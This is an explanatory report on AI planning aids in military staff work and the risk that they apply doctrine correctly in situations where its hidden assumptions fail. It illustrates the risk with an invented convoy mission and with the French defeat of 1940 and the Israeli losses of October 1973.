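# AI in military planning and the risk of applying doctrine correctly where it does not fit

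## Military planning, doctrine and AI planning aids

In military planning, a commander and a staff turn an order from above into instructions that units can carry out. The commander makes the decisions and is responsible for the result. On the staff, intelligence officers study the enemy and the ground, operations officers design the plan, logisticians calculate the supplies it will need, and lawyers, engineers and signallers look for reasons it can't be carried out. A battalion staff may have a couple of dozen people, while a theatre headquarters employs hundreds.

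Armed forces now use planning aids, software that helps a staff analyse a mission or produce, compare or check plans. Many draw on doctrine, a force's officially approved guidance on how to plan and fight. An aid can follow doctrine correctly and still produce a plan that fails, because the plan depends on a condition that the doctrine does not include and that is false in this case.

### What doctrine is for

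Doctrine includes both broad principles, such as concentrating force at the decisive point, and specific numbers. US Army staff manuals include a table of planning ratios that calls for at least three attackers per defender when attacking a prepared position. Such figures come from what worked in past wars and exercises, not from first principles. Written doctrine also lets people who have never met work together quickly. An engineer company that joins an unfamiliar brigade already knows what "breach" means, what reports the brigade expects and roughly how the attack will unfold.

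The preface of the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine* says that the publication is authoritative but "requires judgement in its application". American joint publications have a similar notice that commanders should follow the guidance unless, in their judgment, exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. Both notices rely on a person to recognise exceptions and do not list them. Software given these publications therefore needs another source for that judgment.

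One reason for the caution is that doctrine is always somewhat old. Forces write it before the next war starts, and opponents can read much of what they publish. Forces do revise it. The change record in NATO's *Allied Joint Publication (AJP)-5(B)*, the alliance's planning doctrine, lists alignment with the 2022 Strategic Concept, a new treatment of multi-domain operations, and risk-management steps written into every planning stage. But tactics and weapons keep changing between editions.

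### The Joint Planning Process in a small mission

In the US armed forces, "joint" means involving more than one service. Joint headquarters plan using the Joint Planning Process, a seven-step method set out in Joint Publication 5-0.

A friendly garrison holds a hill town sixty kilometres inland and has four days of food and fuel left. Raiders have twice ambushed lone supply trucks in a gorge on the only paved road. A small joint task force holds the port with forty army trucks that carry six tonnes each, twelve armoured escort vehicles and two helicopters. A navy ship is about to unload 240 tonnes of stores.

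*Planning initiation* begins when the higher headquarters sends an order to get the stores to the town within 72 hours. In her early guidance to the staff, the commander says she wants a plan in six hours and won't leave the port unguarded.

In *mission analysis* the staff states the problem, tasks, limits, facts, assumptions and risks. The order states some tasks and implies others, such as unloading the ship and getting past the gorge. The limits include the 72 hours and a ban on artillery fire near the villages along the road. The number of trucks is a fact. An assumption is something the staff can't yet confirm but must treat as true to continue planning, such as that the bridge in the gorge will bear a loaded truck or that the raiders number about thirty. Someone on the staff is then assigned to confirm each assumption, but the staff can list only the assumptions that someone has thought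 of.

In *course of action development*, the staff drafts candidate plans for carrying out the mission, each called a course of action. The invented force's doctrine requires vehicles to be grouped and heavily escorted where ambush threatens a supply road, so the staff sketches a single convoy of forty trucks with all twelve escorts, moving in one night. It also sketches four groups of ten trucks with three escorts apiece, spread over two nights, and an airlift. The staff soon rules out the airlift because two helicopters, each carrying four tonnes and making five trips a day, would deliver only 120 tonnes in 72 hours, half of what the town needs.

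*Course of action analysis and wargaming* tests the remaining courses of action on paper or on a screen. One officer plays the raiders, and the two sides take turns through action, reaction and counteraction. Twelve escorts drive off thirty raiders who attack the single convoy in the gorge, but when the same thirty attack a group of ten trucks with three escorts, most of the trucks burn.

In *course of action comparison*, the staff scores the plans against criteria it has weighted by importance. Here, the better plan on each criterion gets 2 points and the worse gets 1.

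| Criterion | Weight | Single convoy | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against ambush | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Speed | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Limited loss from any one attack | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Weighted total | | 11 | 7 |

At *course of action approval*, the commander chooses the single convoy but decides to send the medical stores ahead by helicopter. In *plan or order development*, the staff turn her choice into a document with timings, routes, radio frequencies, casualty evacuation and a chain of command, and the units get their orders.

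The Army has its own version, the Military Decision-Making Process. Kuczynski (2023), an analyst at the Center for Army Lessons Learned, describes it in *Military Decision-Making Process* as a systematic way for commanders and staffs to apply "critical and creative thinking and doctrine" to problems. He adds that staffs need time and training to become expert in it. *Military Decision-making Process (MDMP)*, from The Lightning Press, a commercial publisher of military reference books, reproduces the Army's definition, which calls the process iterative, meaning that a staff goes back to earlier steps as it learns more. The Army process also has seven steps, which closely match the joint ones, from receiving the mission to producing the order. The main difference is who uses it. The task force in the example plans jointly, while the transport battalion that gets the convoy order runs the Army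 process on its own share of the work. By then the single convoy is the battalion's mission rather than one option among several.

### Kinds of planning aid

A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that writes and reasons in language. Developers can supply one with doctrine by training it further on the manuals, or by using software that searches the manuals and gives it the relevant passages with each question. Given the task force's order, such a model could draft the mission analysis in a minute or two, list the tasks, propose the single convoy and cite the paragraph on escorts. This appeals to staffs because they have so much text to handle. But language models also have well-known weaknesses. In a review of military decision aids, CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, warns that they can present wrong information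 confidently, fabricate justifications, and make users more willing to accept a mistaken recommendation.

Optimisers work from numbers. The staff states a goal as a quantity to make as small or as large as possible, states the limits, and lets an algorithm search for the best plan inside them. For the supply mission the goal might be the fewest hours to delivery, subject to

- 240 tonnes delivered,
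- no more than 40 trucks and 12 escorts in use,
- at least six escorts with every convoy.

The last line expresses the convoy rule as arithmetic. It also rules out the four-group plan, since four groups with six escorts each would need 24 escort vehicles. An officer can argue with a recommendation she dislikes, but she never sees an option that a constraint has removed.

Simulators run a plan many times with random variation and count how often it succeeds. Doctrine can shape how they model each side's behaviour. If the modelled raiders carry rifles and wait beside the road, ten thousand runs will give a precise estimate of how the convoy fares against that kind of ambush, but not against raiders who attack differently.

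Data platforms gather the information that the staff and the other tools use. The best-known is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the US Defense Department and which grew out of the department's Project Maven. It combines drone video, satellite imagery, troop records, logistics and supply status into one picture (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Such a platform can affect a plan even if it contains no doctrine, because it determines which facts the staff sees and developers can attach models and optimisers to it.

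### How widely forces use them

The number of people using Maven grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by late September. James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, gave these figures at a conference covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The growth coincided with Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran in which the military used Maven for targeting. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, a permanent item in the defence budget, by the end of the fiscal year. The contract ceiling is nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

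The platform now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting as well as targeting, according to remarks by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer reported in *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). He has also said that it replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

The Marine Corps' August 2025 rollout of Maven covered dozens of units, and only on the military's secret-level network. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that since 1 October 2026 a new licence has opened the system to all commands and organisations, including reserves, on any network their people may use. The official message is a little narrower than "all". Vincent notes that it refers back to the units listed in the 2025 guidance and adds the reserve command. Marines already file their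 situation reports through a Maven application instead of by hand. But only some 5,500 Marines, about three percent of an active force of roughly 170,000, used the system in the month before an August training summit.

The Coast Guard's November force plan also includes Maven, on the grounds that the service "must drastically compress decision cycles and increase their accuracy" (quoted in Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). Speed and accuracy may conflict here, since looking for a broken assumption takes time.

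Outside the United States, NATO's operational headquarters announced in April 2025 that the alliance had bought a version of Maven for its own command. *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reported on 30 November that Poland had signed a contract with Palantir for the system. The contract is little evidence of how Polish staffs will plan with it. Ukraine built its own platform, Delta, which puts drone video, satellite images and field reports on a shared map, and the government approved it for general use in February 2023. There is less public evidence about China. Stephen Chen of the *South China Morning Post* reported in June 2024 that researchers at a military college had built an "AI commander" for computer war games and kept it in the laboratory. His report is evidence of research but does not establish what Chinese staffs use.

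All these figures count people who have access to a data platform or have used one. They don't measure how many people used it to write a plan, or how many plans came from software with doctrine built in. They do show that a doctrine-based planning tool added to Maven can reach a very large number of staffs at once, with the same hidden assumptions in every copy.

### When the aid applies doctrine correctly and the plan fails

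Much of doctrine consists of rules of the form "in situation C, do A." Often A works only if another condition, U, also holds, but the rule omits U, perhaps because U held in every war its writers had studied. U is then a hidden assumption, a condition that the doctrine depends on but does not state or check. This report is concerned with plans that fail because U is false, even though the planning aid correctly classified the situation as C and carried out A correctly.

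In the supply mission, C is a supply road under threat of ambush, A is one large, heavily escorted convoy, and U is that the enemy can strike only from close to the road. Suppose the raiders bought drones last month, a few for surveillance and several dozen that carry explosives. The intelligence summary mentions the drones, but neither the convoy rule nor anything else in this force's manuals does. The raiders watch forty trucks line up at the port and follow the roughly three-kilometre column inland. They destroy the leading truck in the gorge and then work back along the column, out of reach of escorts equipped to fight riflemen on the hillside.

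The aid had the facts, and its plan applied the doctrine correctly, given what the text says and what was known of the situation. The comparison table wouldn't have helped the staff either. An officer worried about drones might swap the weights on ambush protection and limited loss, but the two plans would then tie at nine.

When testing planning software, it is more useful to separate conformity, which is whether a plan follows doctrine, from adequacy, which is whether the plan would work in the situation. The single-convoy plan conforms to doctrine but is inadequate. A doctrine writer could object that the plan doesn't apply doctrine correctly, because the preface calls for judgment and a commander with any judgment would have split the convoy. That standard is fair for commanders but useless for testing software. If following a rule counts as correct only when the plan works, doctrine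 can never turn out to be wrong, and no test can distinguish an aid that misinterprets doctrine from one that interprets it correctly but relies on it too heavily.

On this account, a scenario is novel when at least one of the doctrine's hidden assumptions is false. It needn't be rare or look strange. The rule seemed to fit because the gorge, the trucks and the raiders were all familiar.

Planning aids also fail in more ordinary ways, and those call for other repairs.

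| Error | In the supply mission | What exposes it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The aid routes trucks over a second bridge that does not exist | Checking each claim against a map or report | Require a source for every fact |
| Misread doctrine | The manual puts escorts at the front and rear; the aid puts all twelve in front | Reading the plan against the manual | Better search of the manuals, or further training |
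| Bad data | The database lists forty working trucks, but nine are in the workshop | Asking the transport unit | Fresher and cleaner data |
| False hidden assumption | The facts are right and the plan matches the manual, but drones can reach the whole column | Asking what must be true for the rule to work, then checking it | State the condition, check it in each situation, and leave the rule when it fails |

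The remedies don't substitute for one another, and more reliable searching of the manuals can make matters worse. An aid with better search will misquote the convoy rule less often, but it will also apply the rule more consistently in situations where following it dooms the convoy. A buyer who measures only agreement with doctrine would count both changes as improvements.

Real cases often involve more than one kind of failure. If no report had mentioned the drones, the staff would have had both an intelligence gap and a rule that did not account for drones, and closing the gap would not have fixed the rule. If another chapter of the manual had told convoys to disperse under drone attack, the aid's error would have been a misreading of doctrine that did cover the case.

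The closest established idea to this risk is what CSET calls a context shift, the tendency of AI systems to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. The two overlap but are not the same. A language model may have been trained on thousands of pages about drones and still recommend the convoy because its instructions are to follow the manual. An optimiser with the six-escort limit has no training data and fails in the same way.

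Plans also fail through bad luck. CSET points out that no system can remove the uncertainty in questions such as what the enemy will do. A convoy that follows a sound rule will therefore sometimes lose trucks, even when all the rule's conditions hold. To blame a hidden assumption for the loss, an investigator has to show that the assumption was false and that the plan would probably have worked had it been true.

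## Finding the assumptions inside a doctrine: France in 1940

The assumption behind the convoy rule is easy to find because the example has only one rule, one road and one enemy. A real manual has hundreds of rules, and its writers seldom recorded what each one depends on. Anyone who wants to field or evaluate a planning aid built on such a manual first has to list those assumptions.

The French army of 1940 is a good case to learn from because historians have studied its doctrine closely, and because within three days in May that doctrine worked at one place and failed at another about a hundred kilometres away. Germany attacked in the west on 10 May, and France signed an armistice on 22 June. The six weeks of fighting killed 124,000 French soldiers, according to The New York Review of Books.

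### The methodical battle

From 1915 to 1917 French generals sent infantry against machine guns in one failed offensive after another. By May 1917 the army had lost nearly a million men, and part of it mutinied. The army then succeeded with a slower method. *From Methodical Battle to Shock and Awe* (Yancy, 2012) describes two model attacks, at La Malmaison in October 1917 and at Montdidier on 8 August 1918, in which French commanders coordinated every move in advance and relied on massed artillery. Montdidier helped open the Allied offensive that ended the war. Between the wars the army wrote the method into its manuals as *bataille conduite*, which English-speaking historians call the methodical battle.

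In an attack, the commander first positioned the infantry, guns, tanks and aircraft. The infantry then advanced to a phase line, a line on the map where every unit stops, drawn at the limit of the guns' supporting fire. It waited there while the guns moved up, then advanced again at the hour set by the timetable. Guns firing over advancing infantry can kill them if the timing is off, so a high headquarters controlled the whole sequence.

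Defence used the same elements. A division on open ground held six or seven kilometres of front to a depth of about five, with outposts forward, a main position along an obstacle, and a stop line of anti-tank guns further back. Artillery was supposed to break up the attack. If the enemy still broke in, reserves counterattacked on orders from higher command.

France had reasons for fighting this way. Its population was half of Germany's. Ng, in *The Twenty Years Armistice and the “Mechanical Force”*, adds that between 1928 and 1935 conscripts served only a year, and that the losses and missing births of the First World War had cut the intake of the late 1930s to about half its normal size. The general staff wanted a method that wasted few lives. Soldiers with a year's service can also keep to a timetable more reliably than they can improvise.

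General Alphonse Georges chaired the commission that wrote the last prewar manual, in 1936. The manual's main idea, according to a history from the French Ministry of Defence, was to begin on the defensive along a continuous front. Small Wars Journal recounts that the commission's members accepted "a certain acceleration of the rhythm of battle" but saw no need to change how the army commanded. They were right to consider the pace of battle, but "a certain acceleration" is too vague to check, and a figure in hours would have been easier to test.

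Robert Doughty, who taught history at West Point, gave the best-known account of where this led. In a passage Yancy quotes, he wrote that France had organised, equipped and trained its army "for the wrong type of war". According to History of War's review of his book *The Seeds of Disaster*, the central assumption was that the next war would resemble the later stages of the last one. In *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army*, Doughty blames the defeat on a failure to see what mechanised forces could do rather than on a shortage of tanks, of which he counts roughly 2,400 on each side.

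### Gembloux, 14–15 May

French commanders expected the main German attack on the plain of central Belgium, around the town of Gembloux, and sent their strongest army there. On 14 May two panzer (armoured) divisions met this army. Their corps commander, General Erich Hoepner, decided not to wait another day for his two infantry divisions.

The next morning, after dive bombers and artillery had attacked the French position, German infantry crossed the railway in front of it at ten past eight. French artillery opened fire on them ten minutes later. The tanks that followed got stuck at the anti-tank obstacle along the line, where French gunners hit them one by one. Soon after noon the commander of one tank regiment, who had lost half his tanks including his own, refused to attack again. Around two o'clock Hoepner called off most of the assault. The worse hit of his two divisions ended the battle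 with 45 to 50 percent of its armoured vehicles knocked out, and no German unit had reached the French guns.

Gunsburg argues in *The Battle of Gembloux, 14–15 May 1940* that the fighting exposed weaknesses in the German method that French doctrine was meant to exploit. *The Gembloux Medal*, on the French government history site Chemins de mémoire, says only that the French "may have won a tactical victory". They had to retreat that night in any case, because the front had broken at Sedan.

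At Gembloux, General Albert Mellier, whose Moroccan Division took the brunt of the attack, ordered a counterattack at 11:30. His tanks and infantry assembled at 14:30 and reached the stop line at about 16:30, where German bombers hit them. By 18:30 the counterattack had failed. Taking about five hours to reach the stop line was very slow, but the delay did little harm because the artillery was still holding the Germans up.

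### Sedan, 13–14 May

Sedan lies on the river Meuse, behind the wooded hills of the Ardennes. French planners estimated that a German force would need five to nine days to get through the hills and could not reach the Meuse for two weeks. In 1938 General André-Gaston Prételat ran an exercise on such an attack and concluded that the Germans could reach the river in 60 hours and cross it in one more day. In 1940 German troops reached it in about 57 hours. Their infantry crossed on the afternoon of 13 May, the fourth day of the campaign, close to Prételat's estimate.

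The 55th Infantry Division, under General Pierre Lafontaine, held the sector. German aircraft bombed it for eight hours. The bombing caused only 56 casualties and destroyed no bunker with a direct hit, but it cut telephone cables that lay in the open and badly frightened the defenders. That evening a false report of German tanks spread through the division, and gunners and infantry fled.

| Time | Germans | French |
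|---|---|---|
| 13 May, about 16:00 | Infantry begin to cross the Meuse | First order to counterattack towards the ridge at Bulson, south of Sedan |
| About 19:00 | Infantry fight through the bunkers | False report of tanks starts the panic |
| 20:00 | Infantry hold the high ground above the crossing | Lafontaine has a plan to retake the river bank |
| 14 May, 01:00 | Engineers finish a bridge | Lafontaine is still looking for approval |
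| 05:00 | Vehicles other than tanks cross | Lafontaine issues his orders |
| 07:20–07:30 | First tanks cross | French tanks start the last two kilometres to the ridge |
| 08:45 | Tanks have reached the ridge minutes earlier | Tanks reach the ridge |
| 10:45 | Reinforcements arrive | Lafontaine orders a retreat; his second column is only now at its starting line |

Nine hours passed between Lafontaine's plan and his orders. He spent them rallying men who had fled, touring headquarters and looking for his corps commander, General Pierre-Paul Gransard, whose permission he wanted. Yancy blames the doctrine for much of this, because it kept commanders far to the rear and decisions at high levels of command. Once Lafontaine had given the orders, his leading tanks needed three and three-quarter hours to reach the ridge. At the same pace, orders at 20:00 would have put them there shortly before midnight,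 more than seven hours before the first German tank crossed the river. This estimate favors the French because it ignores darkness, roads full of fleeing soldiers and units that hadn't yet arrived, but seven hours still left a lot of room for delay.

Slow reporting affected at least one French commander besides Lafontaine. Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail*, an unsigned account and so a weak source, describes another crossing of the Meuse, at Houx in Belgium. German troops crossed before midnight on 12 May, but the French corps commander didn't hear of it until seven the next morning. According to Chemins de mémoire, more tank battalions near Sedan were ready to join the fight but received no orders.

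### The assumption table

An analyst can turn the two battles into a list of assumptions by asking what had to be true of the enemy, the ground or the force itself for each rule to work. The analyst can then ask what a staff could have observed, before the battle was lost, if that condition were false.

| Rule | Hidden assumption | Observable sign that it is false | Seen in 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
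| Senior commanders approve each counterattack | Reports go up and orders come down before the enemy finishes his next step | In exercises, report-to-movement time exceeds the time an enemy needs to bridge a river | Sedan: nine hours from plan to orders, and nine from the German crossing to a finished bridge. Gembloux: five hours from order to stop line, but the front held |
| Artillery stops the attack | Guns, crews and telephone lines keep working under air attack | The enemy can keep bombers over the guns all day; cables lie in the open | Sedan: cables cut, gunners fled. Gembloux: bombs overturned the guns of two batteries, which later returned to action |
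| Tanks advance at the infantry's pace | The ground they are heading for will still be free when they arrive | Enemy tanks cover several times the distance in the same hour | French tanks took 75 minutes over the last two kilometres; German tanks covered nine in less |
| Reserves close any gap in a continuous front | An enemy who breaks through has to pause, and reserves are near enough to use the pause | Enemy armour advances without waiting for its artillery, using aircraft instead | German tanks turned west from Sedan and reached the Channel on 20 May |
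| The weakest divisions guard the most difficult ground | The ground delays an attacker long enough for help to arrive | An exercise gets through much faster than the plan allows | 60 hours in the 1938 exercise, 57 in the campaign, against a planning figure of two weeks |

The last row differs a little from the others because French generals stated their view of the Ardennes openly. The two-week estimate was therefore an ordinary planning assumption, of the kind a staff lists in mission analysis. Prételat had even tested it in an exercise, and the result was so bad for the defenders that officers questioned whether to publish it, for fear of hurting morale. Writing an assumption down and testing it does no good if nobody with authority over the plan has to respond to the result.

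A table like this is easy to write once you know who won, so a fairer test is whether a French staff could have filled in the third column in 1939. They plainly could have done so for the Ardennes row. Any officer with a stopwatch could have measured how long a division took to move after receiving a report, and any inspector could have seen the exposed cables. It was much harder to know in advance how a gun crew would behave after eight hours of dive bombing, and a careful staff would have had to write "unknown" there.

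### Making the table for a current doctrine

The same procedure works on a manual in use today. With the American three-to-one ratio for attacking a prepared position, the first step is to establish what the wars and exercises behind the figure had in common. In most of them, an attacker could gather his troops a few kilometres behind the front without losing many on the way.

Next, the staff puts a number on the condition. For most rules about movement, the useful number is a time. In an invented example, a brigade needs six hours to gather 3,000 soldiers against 1,000 defenders, but enemy drones usually find a gathering of that size within an hour, and rockets follow twenty minutes later. If the strikes put a third of the brigade out of action, it attacks at two to one instead of the planned three to one. According to the account in Small Wars Journal, the French commission of 1936 never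 got as far as comparing its own times with the enemy's.

Then comes the sign and the person who will look for it. Here the sign is enemy fire on assembly areas within an hour or two of their filling up, and the intelligence section can find it in its own log of strikes. The completed row reads:

| Rule | Hidden assumption | Observable sign that it is false | What the staff sees now |
|---|---|---|---|
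| Attack a prepared position at three to one or better | The attackers can gather without heavy loss | Strikes hit assembly areas within two hours of occupation | To be filled in from the strike log before each plan |

The fourth column, which held history in the French table, is now left blank, and someone has to fill it in again for every operation. The form should distinguish "no reports" from "looked and found none".

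Staffs could add rows indefinitely, since every rule also depends on working radios and accurate maps. They can keep the list short by including only assumptions that could be false against this enemy, on this ground, and that would change the plan if they were. The officer who plays the enemy in wargames is well placed to write the first draft, because that job already involves looking for ways to make the plan fail.

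Checking a doctrine rule by rule can still miss an assumption that underlies the whole manual. Yancy, who urges doctrine writers to recheck their assumptions frequently, cites American strategic bombing after 1945. Its doctrine assumed unlimited war against an industrial country. Vietnam was a limited war against a country with little industry, and the bombing campaign was indecisive. A staff that checked only the rules for choosing and hitting targets might have found nothing wrong. So the table needs at least one row for the kind of war the doctrine's writers had in mind. Testers can then turn the rows into scenarios for a planning aid, as a later section describes.

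### Was it the doctrine?

Many historians think doctrine is a poor explanation for France's defeat in 1940. Shuster (2023), in *Trying Not to Lose It*, argues that the decisive failure came before the fighting began. General Maurice Gamelin, the Allied supreme commander, planned for only one German course of action, an advance through central Belgium, and sent his best mobile forces to meet it. His first version of the plan kept much of the Seventh Army in reserve near Reims, but by March 1940 he had committed it to a rapid advance to Breda, in the Netherlands. Shuster argues that bad doctrine and tactics only worsened a position that was "already hopeless".

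In The Strategy Bridge's *Were the French Really Doomed to Defeat in 1940?*, the French officer Louis-Guilhem Larchet argues that Gamelin went against his own doctrine by committing his strategic reserves to Belgium. Intersec (2024) makes the same argument and quotes the historian Don Alexander's view that the manoeuvre did not come from "an outdated tactical doctrine". It also recounts that when the minister Édouard Daladier demanded a counterattack "like 1918", Gamelin replied that he had no reserves for one.

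If this account is right, the doctrine on reserves was sound and the commander ignored it. A planning aid that only enforced the French manuals would have correctly flagged the dash for Breda, but it would not have flagged Lafontaine's wait for permission. The French case therefore supports checking each rule separately, although that is slower, rather than trusting doctrine less in general.

Other explanations also have good evidence. Ng thinks leaving the Ardennes to third-rate divisions "probably cost France the war". A report to Gamelin in March 1940 called the defences at Sedan "entirely inadequate", and in April the local army commander asked for four more divisions to work on the defences but didn't get them. Gué (2019), in *L’entraînement de l’armée française pendant l’Entre-deux-guerres et la « drôle de guerre »*, finds that poor training showed in the panics and slow reactions,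 though he gives it less weight than failings of equipment, organisation and doctrine. The French were also unlucky. A senior German general had ordered one short, massive air strike at Sedan instead of the day-long raids that broke the French gunners, but the order arrived too late to change anything.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they explain different things. Gamelin's plan had sent the best Allied armies into Belgium, so a breach at Sedan put a German force behind them. That explains why the breach was fatal, but not why the bridgehead survived its first night. Intersec attributes its survival to too few French forces in the sector, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly 300 tanks the French had available for counterattacks around Sedan on 14 May. Those tanks arrived late and piecemeal. The French were short of time, and the methodical battle used up a great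 deal of it.

It is less clear how much of the delay was due to the doctrine and how much to Lafontaine. At Gembloux the corps commander, General Henri Aymes, had ordered his units in advance to counterattack at once if tanks broke in, so the doctrine evidently allowed a French general to give permission beforehand. Some of the nine hours must have been lost because two men spent the night failing to find each other.

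### What Gembloux can and cannot show

At Gembloux in 1940, French methods worked for two days against two panzer divisions with strong air support. That rules out the simplest explanation for the French defeat, that these methods could not work against tanks and dive bombers. The battle is also consistent with the idea that the doctrine failed where its assumptions did not hold.

It can't establish that idea, because too much else differed between the two places.

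| | Gembloux | Sedan |
|---|---|---|
| French troops | Moroccan regulars and well-equipped motorised infantry, with high morale | Mostly reservists over thirty, who had spent their time on construction instead of training |
| Ground | Open plain with a railway as the obstacle | River and wooded hills, with half-built bunkers |
| Width of front | Close to what the doctrine prescribed for open ground | 20 kilometres for one division, with a second still moving in to shorten it |
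| German attack | Frontal and hurried, without waiting for the infantry divisions | Three panzer divisions with months of preparation |

Moving the Moroccan Division to Sedan might have saved the sector without any change of doctrine, and Hoepner might have broken through at Gembloux if he had waited a day. The Germans were planning a larger, better prepared attack there for 17 May, but the French retreated before it could take place.

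The battle of Sedan allows a better comparison, because the French troops and the river were much the same along the whole front. German bombers concentrated on the centre. On the southern flank they left most of the French guns alone, and those guns destroyed 81 of the 96 rubber boats that one panzer division had brought up for its crossing. On the western flank, heavy shelling kept another division from crossing until troops from the centre came to help. So French artillery did what the doctrine required wherever its crews stayed at their guns. This is fairly good evidence for the artillery row of the table, although both flanking divisions had lent their heavy guns to the centre and so attacked with less support. We can't make a similar comparison for the row on approving counterattacks, because no French commander at Sedan counterattacked promptly that night.

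## Deciding whether doctrine caused a failure: Israel in 1973 and Ukraine in 2023

There are usually too many explanations for a defeat, as there were for Sedan, and a staff investigating a failed plan has the same problem whether officers or software wrote the plan. Investigators will remove a sound rule from the planning aid if they wrongly blame the doctrine, and leave a bad one in if they wrongly blame the troops.

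Four questions help to tell the explanations apart.

| Question | Answer that points to a false hidden assumption | Answer that points elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Was the doctrine followed? | Yes | No: look at orders, training and supply |
| Did its conditions hold? | No, at least one was false | Yes: look for mistakes or bad luck |
| Would full execution have worked? | No | Yes: the force lacked means or time |
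| Did a changed method later work with similar means? | Yes | No: perhaps no method would have worked |

Following a doctrine includes having the units, equipment and training it requires. A commander who attacks with a third of the engineers the manual calls for hasn't tested the manual, even if he follows the rest of it closely. "Full execution" means the same attack against the same enemy, with everything the doctrine requires. Nobody can rerun a battle, so judging whether full execution would have succeeded is always partly a guess.

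The last question relies on something that did happen. If an army loses with one method and wins a week later with another, using much the same men and tanks, a shortage of men and tanks probably didn't cause the defeat. The enemy also has to be about as strong as before, or the new method may look good only because the enemy had weakened.

### Two assumptions in October 1973

In June 1967 Israel defeated Egypt, Jordan and Syria in six days and took the Sinai Peninsula as far as the Suez Canal. On 6 October 1973 Egypt attacked across the canal while Syria attacked the Golan Heights. Gawrych's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a study for the US Army's staff college, reports that by dawn the next day about 50,000 Egyptian soldiers were on the east bank and only 280 had died getting there.

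Two Israeli assumptions failed that week, and they are easy to confuse. One was the intelligence service's belief that Egypt would not cross the canal without first winning air superiority, which it had no means of doing (The Cairo Review, 2023). Egypt instead relied on Soviet anti-aircraft missiles, which could protect a strip of ground beyond the canal. That was all President Anwar Sadat wanted, because he meant to inflict heavy losses, hold some land and bargain from there. Israel's director of military intelligence had promised 48 hours' warning of any attack, and Gawrych notes that all the country's war plans depended on getting it.

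That was an ordinary planning assumption, which officers had stated openly, like the French estimate for the Ardennes.

The other assumption was part of the armoured doctrine. In 1967 tank brigades with little or no infantry had raced across the Sinai. Afterwards the army put its money into tanks, converted several infantry brigades to armour and left mechanised infantry to mop up. Under this doctrine, tanks would charge on their own and stampede the enemy through what The Jerusalem Post calls "armor shock". They would outrun their artillery, so the air force would bomb whatever the guns couldn't reach.

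This worked only if infantry could not hurt tanks from far away and if aircraft were free to help. In 1972 American troops in Vietnam met infantry with a new Soviet guided missile, the Sagger, which could destroy a tank at 3,000 yards, about the working range of a tank's own gun. The infantry weapons Israeli crews were used to had a range of under 300 yards. The Jerusalem Post recounts that Israel received the details, but that another anti-tank weapon for infantry made little impression. An officer drawing up an assumption table that year could have included a row for the assumption about infantry, with the range of their anti-tank weapons as the sign to look for.

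Experts disagree about which assumption did more harm. A book chapter, *Strategic surprise or fundamental flaws?*, reports that the consensus in the first decade after the war was that the lack of warning was to blame, while many later writers blamed poor preparation for war. Murray (2014), in *The 1973 Yom Kippur War*, thinks the way the Arab armies fought surprised Israel more than the timing of the attack. The Israeli counterattack of 8 October is a good case for separating these explanations, because two days had passed since the surprise attack and the first reserve divisions had arrived.

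### The counterattack of 8 October

The main force was a reserve armoured division under General Avraham Adan. It had 183 tanks in three brigades but only four artillery pieces, and most of the air force was busy over the Golan. The chief of staff, David Elazar, gave the division a cautious task. It would move from north to south along the Egyptian bridgeheads, staying at least three kilometres from the canal and so clear of the heaviest concentration of anti-tank weapons. Ariel Sharon's division would wait in reserve.

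The plan was disrupted before the attack started. Shortly after midnight the front commander, Shmuel Gonen, told Adan to head for the Israeli forts on the canal and get ready to cross. Just before the start he held one brigade back to deal with an Egyptian attack, and another was still on the road. The one remaining brigade, with fifty tanks, took the wrong route, missed the Egyptian flank and had to turn and attack head-on, and then half of it stopped to refuel.

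At 11:00, 25 Israeli tanks charged an Egyptian infantry division supported by a tank brigade. They got within 800 metres of the canal before missiles, tanks and artillery destroyed 18 in a few minutes. At 13:30 two more battalions set off. Heavy fire stopped one, and the other drove its 25 tanks into a prepared killing zone and lost 18. The Egyptians captured its commander and put him on television that evening. Gonen thought the Egyptian army was collapsing and had meanwhile sent Sharon's division south, but then had to call it back. By night Adan had about 100 tanks left. Jennings (2024), in *Penetrate, Disintegrate, and Exploit*, puts the losses over two days of fighting at 40 percent of all Israeli armour in the Sinai.

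Adan wrote afterwards that "we were prisoners of our own doctrine", meaning the belief that the army had to attack as fast as possible and carry the fighting onto the enemy's ground. The commanders followed the doctrine in that broad sense, but they departed from Elazar's order, which would have kept the tanks away from most of the missiles. A defender of the doctrine can fairly argue that changing orders and a navigation error ruined a sensible plan. Gawrych concedes that Adan might have had some success if Sharon had stayed beside him.

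I give that defence less weight because two other divisions, under different commanders, also lost many tanks on the days before and after, and a wrong road doesn't explain all three cases. The division already in the Sinai had 291 tanks when the war began and about 100 by the end of the next morning. Against Elazar's wishes, Sharon launched a string of counterattacks on 9 October, lost about fifty tanks and took no ground.

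Even so, the doctrine doesn't fully explain the losses. Gawrych attributes most of those in the first two days to attempts to reach the surrounded forts, which the army made partly because it refused to abandon its soldiers. Shock also contributed. A deputy division commander told The Forward that a surprised officer reacts by "executing the plans you've already prepared, even if they're no longer appropriate".

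There is also good reason to doubt the popular story that missiles beat tanks. The CIA (1975) judged that enemy tanks had hit at least 75 percent of the Israeli tanks destroyed in the war, and that suitable tactics could counter the missiles. Its figure covers the entire war on both fronts, including the Golan, where Syria attacked with more than 1,200 tanks. Missiles may well have caused a larger share of the losses on 8 October, but Egyptian tanks and guns were also firing that day. The hidden assumption is better stated as the belief that tanks could break a prepared position without supporting infantry and artillery. A table listing only the Sagger anti-tank missile would have missed much of what was wrong.

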